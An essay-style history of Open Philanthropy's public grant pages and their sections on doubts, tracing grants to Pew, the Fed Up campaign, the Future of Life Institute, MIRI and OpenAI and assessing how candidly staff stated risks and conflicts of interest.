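# Open Philanthropy's "risks and reservations" sections in public grant writeups

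## Why the funder published its doubts, and what the early sections said (2007 to 2016)

Open Philanthropy, an American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants in areas that include global health, farm animal welfare and the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For about a decade it published web pages on individual grants. On the longer pages, staff explained why they had recommended the grant, and many of these pages had a section listing their doubts: ways the grant could fail or do harm, and concerns about the recipient. The section's heading varied, with "Risks and reservations" being one version, and some long pages had no such section.

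Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Karnofsky's *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) introduced a branch of GiveWell's research that would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a partnership with GiveWell in June 2012 and became the main source of money. By late August 2014 GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project. It was part of GiveWell until June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), so the early grant pages appear under either name. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the word "open" had signaled openness to many causes and unusual transparency. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and wrote about the potential downsides of new hires.

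### Reasons for openness

Karnofsky argued for this kind of openness years before GiveWell Labs existed. In *Transparency, measurement, humility*, a December 2007 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that when large foundations kept their data and reasoning confidential, he saw "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time." He argued that choosing where to give takes so many judgment calls that any donor, however clever, can be wrong, so donors should let as many people as possible look at their reasoning.

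Commenters objected that Bill Gates, Karnofsky's example, already had advisory boards and expert staff, and that an open invitation would bring Gates a lot of fraud and bad advice. Karnofsky conceded that Gates was a poor example and that he had overstated how much foundations lose by going without public feedback. He still objected to secrecy because it also deprives individual donors of research they could use.

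By 2012 GiveWell staff were looking for objections as a regular step in grantmaking. GiveWell's *US Cochrane Center (USCC) gets our first “quick grant” recommendation* describes a $100,000 grant to a group that supports systematic reviews of medical evidence. Staff spent about six weeks looking for persuasive counterarguments, partly by asking other funders whether they had good reasons not to pay for the center's work. They also decided that, for later quick grants, colleagues who had taken little part in the investigation would join a call to test the case for the grant. In a reservations section, the funder publishes some of the objections raised on such a call. Open Philanthropy later said its grant pages were meant to lay out "our thinking, including our hopes for and reservations about a given ..." It wrote about most grants in depth until September 2016, when the policy changed.

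Open Philanthropy gave its fullest defense of the practice in *Challenges of Transparency* (2014), which explains why it published despite the trouble. Drafting for the public sharpened the staff's thinking, and grantees who read the drafts often corrected key points. Publishing also made its writing more credible. Few readers check every claim on a page, but a reader can pick one that looks doubtful and follow the links and footnotes to the evidence. Because readers might check any claim, a staff member who had not written the text reviewed most public pages statement by statement, and authors marked their guesses as guesses. The post adds that new donors had very little to read about how to give well.

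This list does not include correction by strangers, the benefit Karnofsky had stressed in 2007. The corrections that staff mentioned in 2014 came from the grantees.

The general norm behind the style got its name on December 1, 2017, when Luke Muehlhauser published *Reasoning Transparency*. Muehlhauser was a researcher at the funder and had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical work on AI safety. Muehlhauser (2017) wanted readers to be able to tell how they should change their views in response to what they read. He mainly recommended opening with a linked summary, showing which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and indicating how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. Support could range from a careful reading of studies the author feels qualified to judge to a vague impression from conversations,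 as long as the author tells the reader which it is. His "extreme" model was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes, and he thought most analysts, including those at Open Philanthropy, should not spend that much effort.

Muehlhauser did not set a rule for grant pages or ask for a reservations section, and he wrote after the early pages had appeared. His norm is still a fair test of them. To meet it, the staff would have to state, for each doubt they published, how likely they thought the bad outcome was and how they knew.

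### What grantees saw before publication

The main drawback of the practice, as a heading in the 2014 post puts it, is that "information about us is information about grantees." A funder that publicly says a grant may fail also tells everyone that a particular organization may fail, which could drive away that organization's other donors. Open Philanthropy worried that good groups would avoid working with it if the relationship exposed them in this way. Staff therefore sent grantees examples of past writeups at the start, often tried to agree on an initial text before making the grant, and gave grantees ample time to comment on drafts. Some drafts took weeks or months to negotiate. Staff generally hesitated to publish a page that made a grantee highly uncomfortable, and they would rework the language until it conveyed the important parts of their view and eased the grantee's fear that it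 would give a misleading impression. Grantees could also retract nonpublic information, including the fact that they had talked to the funder.

This could change the printed doubts in ways readers could not see. A sharp sentence could become milder, and a doubt based on confidential information could disappear along with that information. The whole page could also become shorter. Open Philanthropy said it sometimes wrote very little about a grant because of staff time or other factors, such as a grantee's discomfort with what staff would want to share. It wanted to be able to do this without the short page seeming extremely unusual. As a result, readers could not tell whether a page was short because staff were busy or because the grantee was unhappy. The absence of a printed reservation is therefore weak evidence that staff had none.

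The problem was worse for policy grants. In *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, GiveWell staff reported that they had agreed to a review process for public updates, and that they would publish fewer updates because the process would take both sides so much time. The recipient of a grant for a monetary policy campaign allowed its proposal to be published only in a redacted version that had, in the funder's words, "a somewhat less overtly progressive tone."

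Grantee review is also useful because grantees can correct the funder's factual errors. It did not remove all criticism, as the complaints about the Future of Life Institute show.

### The first pages, 2014 and early 2015

Open Philanthropy wrote about its doubts on grant pages before it gave them their own section. In July 2014 it explained a $3 million grant to Pew's Public Safety Performance Project, which helps American states pass laws that reduce their prison populations (Open Philanthropy 2014). The doubts are inside a long review of the project's record, where a reader looking only for a section called "Risks" could easily miss them. Staff plotted prison populations before and after each reform and saw a meaningful change of trend in five or six states. In four it was too early to tell, and in fourteen they saw no noticeable change. They became less confident in the project's effect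 after comparing these states with the ones that had not received Pew's intensive help, where prison growth had also slowed. They concluded that the data were consistent with a large effect but also with little or none, which is a serious doubt about a grantee's record.

GiveWell's *CPD Full Employment Campaign Grant* (2014), published two months later, described a $100,000 grant to the Center for Popular Democracy (CPD), a progressive advocacy group. CPD was starting a campaign, later called Fed Up, to press the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates low until employment recovered. Near the end of the page, still without a heading, staff listed four "reasons for concern." They might be wrong about which economic policy was beneficial. A successful campaign might weaken the central bank's independence, though they thought this very unlikely because outside groups already lobbied the Fed.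 CPD was reluctant to publish its plans because it might face opponents. CPD might also spend the money on ends the funder considered harmful, since the two did not fully agree on economics.

The doubts had their own heading by February 2015, when Open Philanthropy (2015) gave the campaign another $750,000. Under "Risks to the success of the grant," staff wrote that the campaign might do harm or might achieve nothing, and that they considered the latter more likely than not. They justified the grant as a bet on a small probability of a very large benefit. They suggested that even a chance below 0.1 percent of an important change in Fed policy could have a high expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability). At exactly 0.1 percent, $750,000 breaks even if the change is worth $750 million, which is small compared with the cost of a recession. Staff had done no formal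 cost-effectiveness analysis, so the argument rests on orders of magnitude.

Staff discussed the possible harms at greater length. One was that the campaign would break up a technocratic consensus supporting the Fed, but they doubted this consensus existed, since major newspapers already took opposite sides on Fed decisions. They considered a stronger counter-campaign by advocates of higher rates "a substantial risk," and noted that a critical *Wall Street Journal* editorial and a conservative group's press conference had already followed one of the campaign's meetings. Perhaps most important, they might be wrong about the economics, and inflation could rise sharply or low rates could make the financial system unstable. They answered that wider debate is useful even if the funder is mistaken, and that a campaign is more likely to succeed when it is pushing in the right direction. The second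 argument is weak because it relies on Fed officials to tell good pressure from bad and would excuse almost any advocacy grant.

### The Future of Life Institute grant of August 2015

The first long list of reservations about an AI grant came that summer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million. FLI used about $6 million of this for a research competition that drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy's staff read first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisors. They decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000. Thirty-seven projects received money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision and includes a section headed "Risks and reservations about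 this grant."

These reservations are of four kinds. A grant can produce nothing useful, it can do harm, or it can make no difference because someone else would have paid for the same work. The funder can also have doubts about the grantee's competence or candor that have little to do with the project's merits.

Staff wrote that the most significant risk was that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully to the field of AI safety." They attributed this risk to how young the whole field was, and referred readers to their general report on AI risk. Elsewhere on the page, they said they did not expect to be able to judge the projects' success with confidence, and planned to track publications and conference presentations instead. If the research did prove useless, the funder might therefore not find out for a long time.

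The grant could do harm, because any work in the field might draw attention to AI and so make counterproductive regulation more likely. Staff did answer this concern on the page, saying they expected the grant and similar work, on balance, to make such regulation less likely. But their argument is in the general report, and the grant page gives only the conclusion.

One reservation was that the grant might have little added effect, since staff thought it "fairly likely" that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere. They answered this at more length in another part of the page. The competition itself could hardly have paid for the extra projects, because Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million and had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Under that rule, the competition could not spend its whole budget if it funded any one-year or two-year projects,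 and Open Philanthropy's money removed this obstacle. Staff also thought it far from clear that most of the projects would have found other funders. They cared about the competition as a whole too, because rejecting talented applicants could put them off AI safety research altogether. The reply is reasonable, though it shifts the claimed benefit from the research to the field's morale, which is harder to check.

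Most of the section is complaints about FLI itself, although staff introduced them as "a more minor consideration." The frankest complaint is about candor. FLI was helping to choose good research while also asking for money, so it had reason both to point out weaknesses in the proposals and to make them look good. FLI shared all the proposals and the written panel reports, but GiveWell recorded cases in which staff felt that FLI had not sufficiently called certain issues to their attention. In one case, FLI wanted an early estimate of the funder's contribution and supplied a count of high-quality proposals based on a poll of reviewers. When staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the count had implied.

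Other complaints were about planning. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible, or how to negotiate the 15 percent cap on overhead with their universities. FLI had also advised finalists, based on input from its expert reviewers, that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. This pushed some budgets so low that applying was hardly worth the work. Several applicants told staff that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Staff thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed, and that it might partly explain why deep learning was underrepresented among the winners, but they had not been able to ask the applicants who left. Staff made this remark in a sub-item of a list they had labeled minor, but it may be the most consequential one on the page, because deep learning went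 on to become the basis of nearly all advanced AI.

The last complaint was that FLI ran entirely on volunteers and had no public relations professional, but staff noted that the publicity had gone well. They did not rebut the complaints about candor and planning, but judged that these were not major issues for the grant going forward. For their own future competitions, they concluded that they should have people from the academic field check the application process and the messages to applicants beforehand. Staff also took responsibility ("We view this as our mistake") for a relatively significant misunderstanding, which arose because they had not told FLI how much time they expected for reviewing its press release.

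The section does only moderately well by Muehlhauser's later test. Staff recounted what had happened between them and FLI in enough detail for a reader to judge it, but they described the danger of bad regulation only as "some risk," which could mean almost anything. They also left out an obvious reason for doubt, GiveWell analysts' personal ties to people at FLI and MIRI. They disclosed these under a separate heading, "Relationship disclosures," without discussing whether the ties might have affected the staff's judgment. An FLI contact who was highly involved in running the competition was a friend and former coworker of a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision. Two MIRI researchers had proposals in the competition, and MIRI's executive director shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts.

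FLI's staff read the page before Open Philanthropy published it. The published criticisms are still blunt, so at least in this case, review did not limit the section to polite remarks, though nobody outside the two organizations knows what the draft said.

### Shorter sections and changing headings

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI a further $100,000 as general support, which FLI could spend on any of its work. Under "Concerns about the grant," staff doubted that FLI's talent for bringing attention and credibility to AI risk was what other topics needed. They thought its news operation was not highly likely to improve press coverage. They were most skeptical of a planned campaign to persuade universities and cities to divest from makers of nuclear weapons, because they saw only a weak link between divestment and nuclear policy. Most of these doubts were about the grantee or the chance that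 its work would fail. Staff did not rebut most of them, but said they would learn something about FLI whether or not the campaign worked.

The doubt about whether the grant would make a difference had moved to another section of the page, "Room for more funding." Staff wrote there that FLI would fairly likely have raised most or all of the money from other donors. They were not very concerned about this, because they expected those donors to share their values and priorities. Their reasoning seems to be that a like-minded donor whose money FLI no longer needs will spend it on something else that Open Philanthropy would approve of.

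The Fed Up campaign sought more funding the same year, this time $1 million plus matching funds. Under the heading "Risks of the grant," Open Philanthropy called it "an unusually risky grant" but kept the discussion to a paragraph by referring readers to the risks described in 2015. It stated one risk more pointedly than before, that the campaign might keep demanding low interest rates after Open Philanthropy had come to think rates should rise. Staff wrote that they found this risk acceptable but gave no argument for that view.

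| Grant page | Heading of the section on doubts |
|---|---|
| CPD monetary policy campaign, September 2014 | None; "reasons for concern" listed in the text |
| Fed Up campaign, February 2015 | "Risks to the success of the grant" |
| FLI research competition, August 2015 | "Risks and reservations about this grant" |
| FLI general support, 2016 | "Concerns about the grant" |
| Fed Up campaign, 2016 | "Risks of the grant" |
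| MIRI, 2016 | "Risks and reservations" |
| University of California, Berkeley, AI safety center, 2016 | None |
| OpenAI, 2017 | None, in the copy stored in April 2024 |

Open Philanthropy did not always put its doubts about a grant in the reservations section, so readers have to read the whole page to find them. Staff discussed the likelihood of other funding inside that section on one FLI page and outside it on the next. The 2014 Pew page has some of the most damaging analysis of the period in the middle of a review of prison statistics.

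## The MIRI grant page of 2016 and its renewals

In September 2016 MIRI announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was making the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research," and that it was explaining itself at length because donors had found MIRI hard to assess. The page gives a fuller account than any other AI grant page of how staff tested a grantee's work and what they still doubted afterwards.

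In its main research program, Agent Foundations, MIRI tried to work out mathematically how an AI system should reason and make decisions. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the aim was to learn how to design systems that behave as intended even in situations their programmers didn't foresee.

### How staff reviewed the research

Nick Beckstead, the main grant investigator, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work. MIRI sent four papers, one still a draft, and one result it had not yet written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, because the grant might pay for new hires and Beckstead's team wanted to know what another hire would add.

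Four of the five items dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. One reviewer gave the example of a digit of π so far along that nobody can compute it. Classical probability theory puts the chance that it is a 7 at either zero or one, because the digit is fixed, but a sensible person would say one in ten. The fifth item was a paper about systems that reason about computations like their own, such as a program that has to check a new version of itself before installing it.

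Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the papers, with two advisors on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, assessed the unwritten result, known as logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors discussed their impressions in a day-long meeting.

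Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its Agent Foundations research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It was tentative about the research's potential, and some of its advisors thought a version of the research could be very valuable. But the advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

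Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." Staff compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and added that a supervised student would produce substantially more. This is a harsh comparison for MIRI, which spent $1.65 million in 2015, although it covers only the reviewed work.

Staff made an exception for the paper on self-reference, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an outside reviewer's estimate that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. One advisor considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because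 they expected AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. Another thought it about as promising as other proposals, such as those in FLI's competition.

The reviewers were much less impressed by a paper on learning from delayed feedback, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. One wrote that a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two." Another reported problems in the proofs and thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate the results, and perhaps a month or two to write up a correct argument. Because specialists disagreed this much about a single paper, the graduate-student comparison can only be rough.

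### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict how they would turn out. Soares published his predictions and his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% good, 65% "meh," 25% bad | Strongly favorable |
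| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% good, 60% "meh," 20% bad | Neither reviewer much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% good, 57% "meh," 35% bad | Both reviewers negative |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% good, 35% "meh," 40% bad | Very mixed, reviews not published |

MIRI had also warned that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they could discuss the work at much greater length than they had time for. MIRI gave this warning before the reviews, so it was not an excuse made up afterward. But a funder that fully accepted the argument would have no outside check on MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy reported the warning on the grant page and replied that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

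The *HOL* paper counts somewhat against MIRI's warning, because an outside reviewer with the right background saw its merits. But the paper contains little about AI safety, so the reviewer mostly praised the logic and the engineering.

### The reservations and the case for the grant

The "Risks and reservations" section has four points. Elsewhere on the page, staff gave an argument for the grant that is relevant to each.

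Staff described their doubts about MIRI's technical research, its core work, as a major reservation. They had put great effort into understanding the case for the research and remained unconvinced of its value. But they also doubted their own assessment, because MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic. Staff suggested that this optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. They did not discuss the possibility that it might also come from Christiano's closeness to MIRI's way of thinking.

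MIRI had announced a second research agenda in May 2016, focused on machine learning. Staff listed this both as a reason for hope, since they might like the new work better than Agent Foundations, and as a reservation, since MIRI might have less of an advantage in a field with many other able researchers. MIRI had done very little work on the new agenda, so staff had not reviewed it thoroughly, and they presented both points as guesses.

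The bluntest reservation was that MIRI had done harm. Staff believed that it often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways," and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of its concerns. They thought some researchers had avoided safety work for fear of being associated with MIRI. They also mentioned unprofessional behavior by MIRI staff and thought there could be more harm of this kind. Yet MIRI's public writing was also one of the main reasons for the grant. MIRI had written in depth about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match human values, as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Staff gave no examples of the bad communication or the unprofessional behavior, so readers could not weigh the harm against the credit MIRI deserved for its early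 writing. The 2015 FLI page had been more useful in this respect because it described particular incidents.

Finally, MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and almost no hands-on experience of machine learning, except for one recent hire, Jessica Taylor. Open Philanthropy's staff saw this as a problem because they believed safety research works best when it is close to cutting-edge machine learning. But they also valued MIRI's distance from the mainstream. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and they thought the field would benefit from having some people who focused on how standard approaches could fail. They also expected the grant to increase the number of safety researchers without drawing many away from top AI labs, where they guessed such people would do more good.

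The section did not mention the common concern that another donor would have funded MIRI anyway. Elsewhere on the page, staff argued that MIRI was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research they could support.

### Choosing $500,000

Staff had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. They decided against it mainly because of their doubts about Agent Foundations. But they found it hard to settle on another figure, and wrote that one could make a case for anything between $0 and $1.5 million a year.

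Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI." It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse the organization strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. It expected to give similar amounts to higher-end academic researchers in the field, but warned readers not to conclude that MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs. Part of the money was a "participation grant," because senior MIRI staff had put several times as much effort into the review as charities typically put into GiveWell's.

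The wide range was an honest admission of uncertainty, but a dollar figure is a poor way to express an opinion. The amount reflected a low opinion of the research, credit for past work and payment for MIRI's time, and nobody can tell from the total how much each contributed. It was also the largest grant MIRI had ever received. A donor who saw only the amount could easily have mistaken it for a strong endorsement, so donors had to read the page to understand Open Philanthropy's view.

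Staff said there was a strong chance that they would renew the grant after a year. They planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, they would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case that MIRI's research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or new benefits of some other kind. The last condition is loose enough that MIRI could have met it without changing its research.

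### MIRI's response

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement and that the reviews were "generally negative." It considered the criticisms reasonable on the whole, and either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve. Its main rebuttal was its work on logical induction, which outside reviewers had not seen.

In the published replies, Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling on its own, but explained how they were connected. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relationships, so two statements known to exclude each other get probabilities that add up to no more than one. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of π, it should give a late digit the same probability of being a 5 as a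 3. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who judged each paper separately could easily miss this, although one advisor noticed the conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting.

Soares attributed most of the disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs about AI in general. Soares was more pessimistic than they were about making smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first. If Soares was right about the source of the disagreement, better mathematics papers would not have changed the advisors' minds about the agenda's value.

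### The renewals of 2017 and 2019

Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected and gave much more, awarding $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons.

One was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation. In 2016, staff had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Staff wrote that their advisors' views, on balance, still left them skeptical of the research, but that they now had a much more robust case that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable."

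One enthusiastic reviewer should not change an average opinion much, and staff did not say that this one had. The review did weaken the worry that no first-rate outsider would ever think the work was good, which matters if the grant is a bet on a small chance of a very large benefit, as the Fed Up grant had been. Staff neither named the reviewer nor quoted the review on the grant page, though they had published many of the negative reviews in 2016. Readers could therefore examine the evidence against MIRI more closely than the evidence that helped raise its funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year.

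The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it was less concerned that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. This concern had helped limit the 2016 grant. MIRI could therefore receive more money without staff thinking much better of it.

The new amount also had a clearer basis. Staff aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year. MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided paying more than half of a grantee's costs, to keep the grantee from depending on it too heavily.

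The 2017 page has no reservations section. Staff summarized their doubts about the research and linked to the 2016 page for the rest. They did not say whether MIRI had become more diplomatic or moved closer to academia, or whether the machine learning agenda had produced anything.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) is even shorter. It describes a two-year grant, made in February 2019 and increased that November, totaling $2,652,500. Staff saw "the basic pros and cons" much as they had in earlier writeups, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The page does not explain why those judgments led to this figure.

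Open Philanthropy repeated the sentence about pros and cons in 2020, when it gave MIRI another $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) calculated that this and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had aimed for half in 2017. The four general support grants from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14.6 million. The page for the first grant, of $500,000, was still the only detailed public account of the doubts about them.

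### The promised account and later events

Even on the 2016 page, staff gave only their high-level conclusions about Agent Foundations and promised to add the detailed reasoning later. A copy of the page archived in April 2024 still contains the promise but not the reasoning.

In a 2017 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, which MIRI recommended to its readers, Dewey gave part of the account that staff had promised. Dewey estimated about a 10 percent chance that this kind of research, once mature, would significantly help people build safe AI, and thought that training AI systems to reason in ways humans approve of was more promising. The grant page gave no such explicit probability. But these were Dewey's own views, and some colleagues and advisors disagreed with parts of them, so they do not fully replace the promised account.

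Later events provide only limited evidence about the 2016 doubts. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that a major research project had "largely failed," but this project was separate from the work in the papers that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI had started it in 2017 to look for new foundations for AI that did not depend on today's machine learning methods, while other researchers there continued with more theoretical work. Soares did not know whether the project failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

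The project's failure is more relevant to the renewals. The project had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and MIRI kept most of the work private. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff had asked for a case that would be easier to evaluate, but they then increased their support while MIRI moved much of its effort into research that outsiders could not read.

The advisors' point about deep learning looks stronger now than in 2016, since today's most capable AI systems are built with it and the advisors expected Agent Foundations to be least useful in that case. This does not refute Soares's argument that such systems would be very hard to make safe without the kind of understanding MIRI was looking for.

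MIRI has since turned toward policy and public outreach. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could make the change. Open Philanthropy's reservation about undiplomatic communication matters more now that MIRI works mainly by persuasion, but Open Philanthropy never published the evidence for it.

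## The OpenAI grant page of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million in general support to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, at $10 million a year for three years. The grant was sixty times as large as MIRI's first. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts the year's grants on AI risk at about $40 million, so roughly three quarters of the money went to OpenAI.

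On the grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership," more than on the money. The main expected benefit was the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Staff thought a few leading AI groups outside academia and government would be essential. Such groups could make safety research respectable, give researchers a place to do it, and influence policy if very powerful AI seemed close. Relying largely on their technical advisors, staff judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London lab, best fitted this description. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

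### Where the doubts are

The copy of the page stored in April 2024 has no reservations section. Its sections are "Background," "Case for the grant," "Plans for learning and follow-up," "Our process," "Relationship disclosures" and "Sources." An earlier version could have had one, but there is no sign of it. In a comment on his April 2017 blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Ben Hoffman quoted the page's summary of the case for the grant. The wording is the same in the 2024 copy, so staff seem to have left at least that passage unchanged.

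By 2017 Open Philanthropy explained only selected grants at length, and staff wrote that they had chosen to explain the OpenAI grant largely because of its size and unusual structure. They also said that fully explaining the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult." Someone other than the grant investigator wrote the page, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

The clearest doubt is in the description of OpenAI. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy disagreed with how it described the risks. Staff thought broad distribution might turn out to be a good strategy, but so might the opposite, if institutions had to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to this view. Staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though they wrote that they would not be surprised by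 new ones. They treated the difference mostly as an advantage, because it would make for productive discussion. A reader who wanted the case against openness could find it through the page's source list, which includes Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*

Another doubt appears in a note on why the grant was so large. Staff wrote that they would invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact." Taken literally, this means they thought the grant would probably not achieve its main aim. Staff had been more direct about the odds on the 2015 Fed Up page, but readers of the OpenAI page have to infer them from a general remark about the whole cause.

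In the same note, Open Philanthropy mentions its usual reluctance to provide too much of a grantee's budget, but staff were comfortable in this case because OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere. According to figures OpenAI released later, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). If those totals include the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the donations, a substantial share but well below the half it generally treated as a limit.

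When considering renewal after three years, staff planned to ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether their involvement was helping it "move towards becoming a positive force for AI safety." This wording allows that OpenAI was not yet a positive force. Staff did not say how likely they thought this was, or what Open Philanthropy would do, as the employer of an OpenAI board member, if they came to believe that OpenAI was doing harm.

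### Personal ties

Under "Relationship disclosures," staff reported that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Staff disclosed a possible conflict of interest but did not assess the risk, which would have required explaining how the ties could have affected the decision and what they had done about it. The ties bear on the central judgment because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors in ranking OpenAI among the two most suitable organizations, and two of the four advisors who had reviewed MIRI's papers now worked at OpenAI. The page does not show whether those two, Amodei and Christiano, gave an opinion on their employer or stayed out of the discussion. Staff also listed "informal relationships" with OpenAI's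 personnel as an aid to communication between the two organizations. That may be true, but friendship can also make it harder for a director to oppose the management.

According to the account of the process, OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the much broader grant. Staff did not explain why they preferred unrestricted support with a board seat to the narrower grant.

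### Risks that staff did not discuss

Staff did not consider whether the grant might speed up AI development, although they wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. They wrote that unrestricted money for this work would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. They also wrote that AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, but did not explain why it would help to fund faster progress if that was the case they most wanted to prepare for.

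Hoffman raised the problem within weeks in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which considered two possibilities. The first was that OpenAI's research was a real step toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A second leading lab would then make a race more likely, because DeepMind could no longer count on a comfortable lead that gave it time to check its work, and OpenAI's published results would help less careful developers catch up. The second possibility, which Hoffman thought more likely, was that the research had little to do with superintelligence. OpenAI would then draw money, talent and attention, including Karnofsky's time, away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly. Hoffman added that he would not be surprised if his opinion changed a lot.

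Several commenters rejected the claim about a race. One pointed out that the AI groups at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were older than OpenAI. Another, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind had done far more to provoke a race when its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and alarmed governments in Asia. A third thought researchers would take safety more seriously if a leading lab promoted it. These are good reasons to think OpenAI was a small part of the race in 2017. Staff could have given them on the grant page, just as they had answered the worry about bad regulation on the FLI page.

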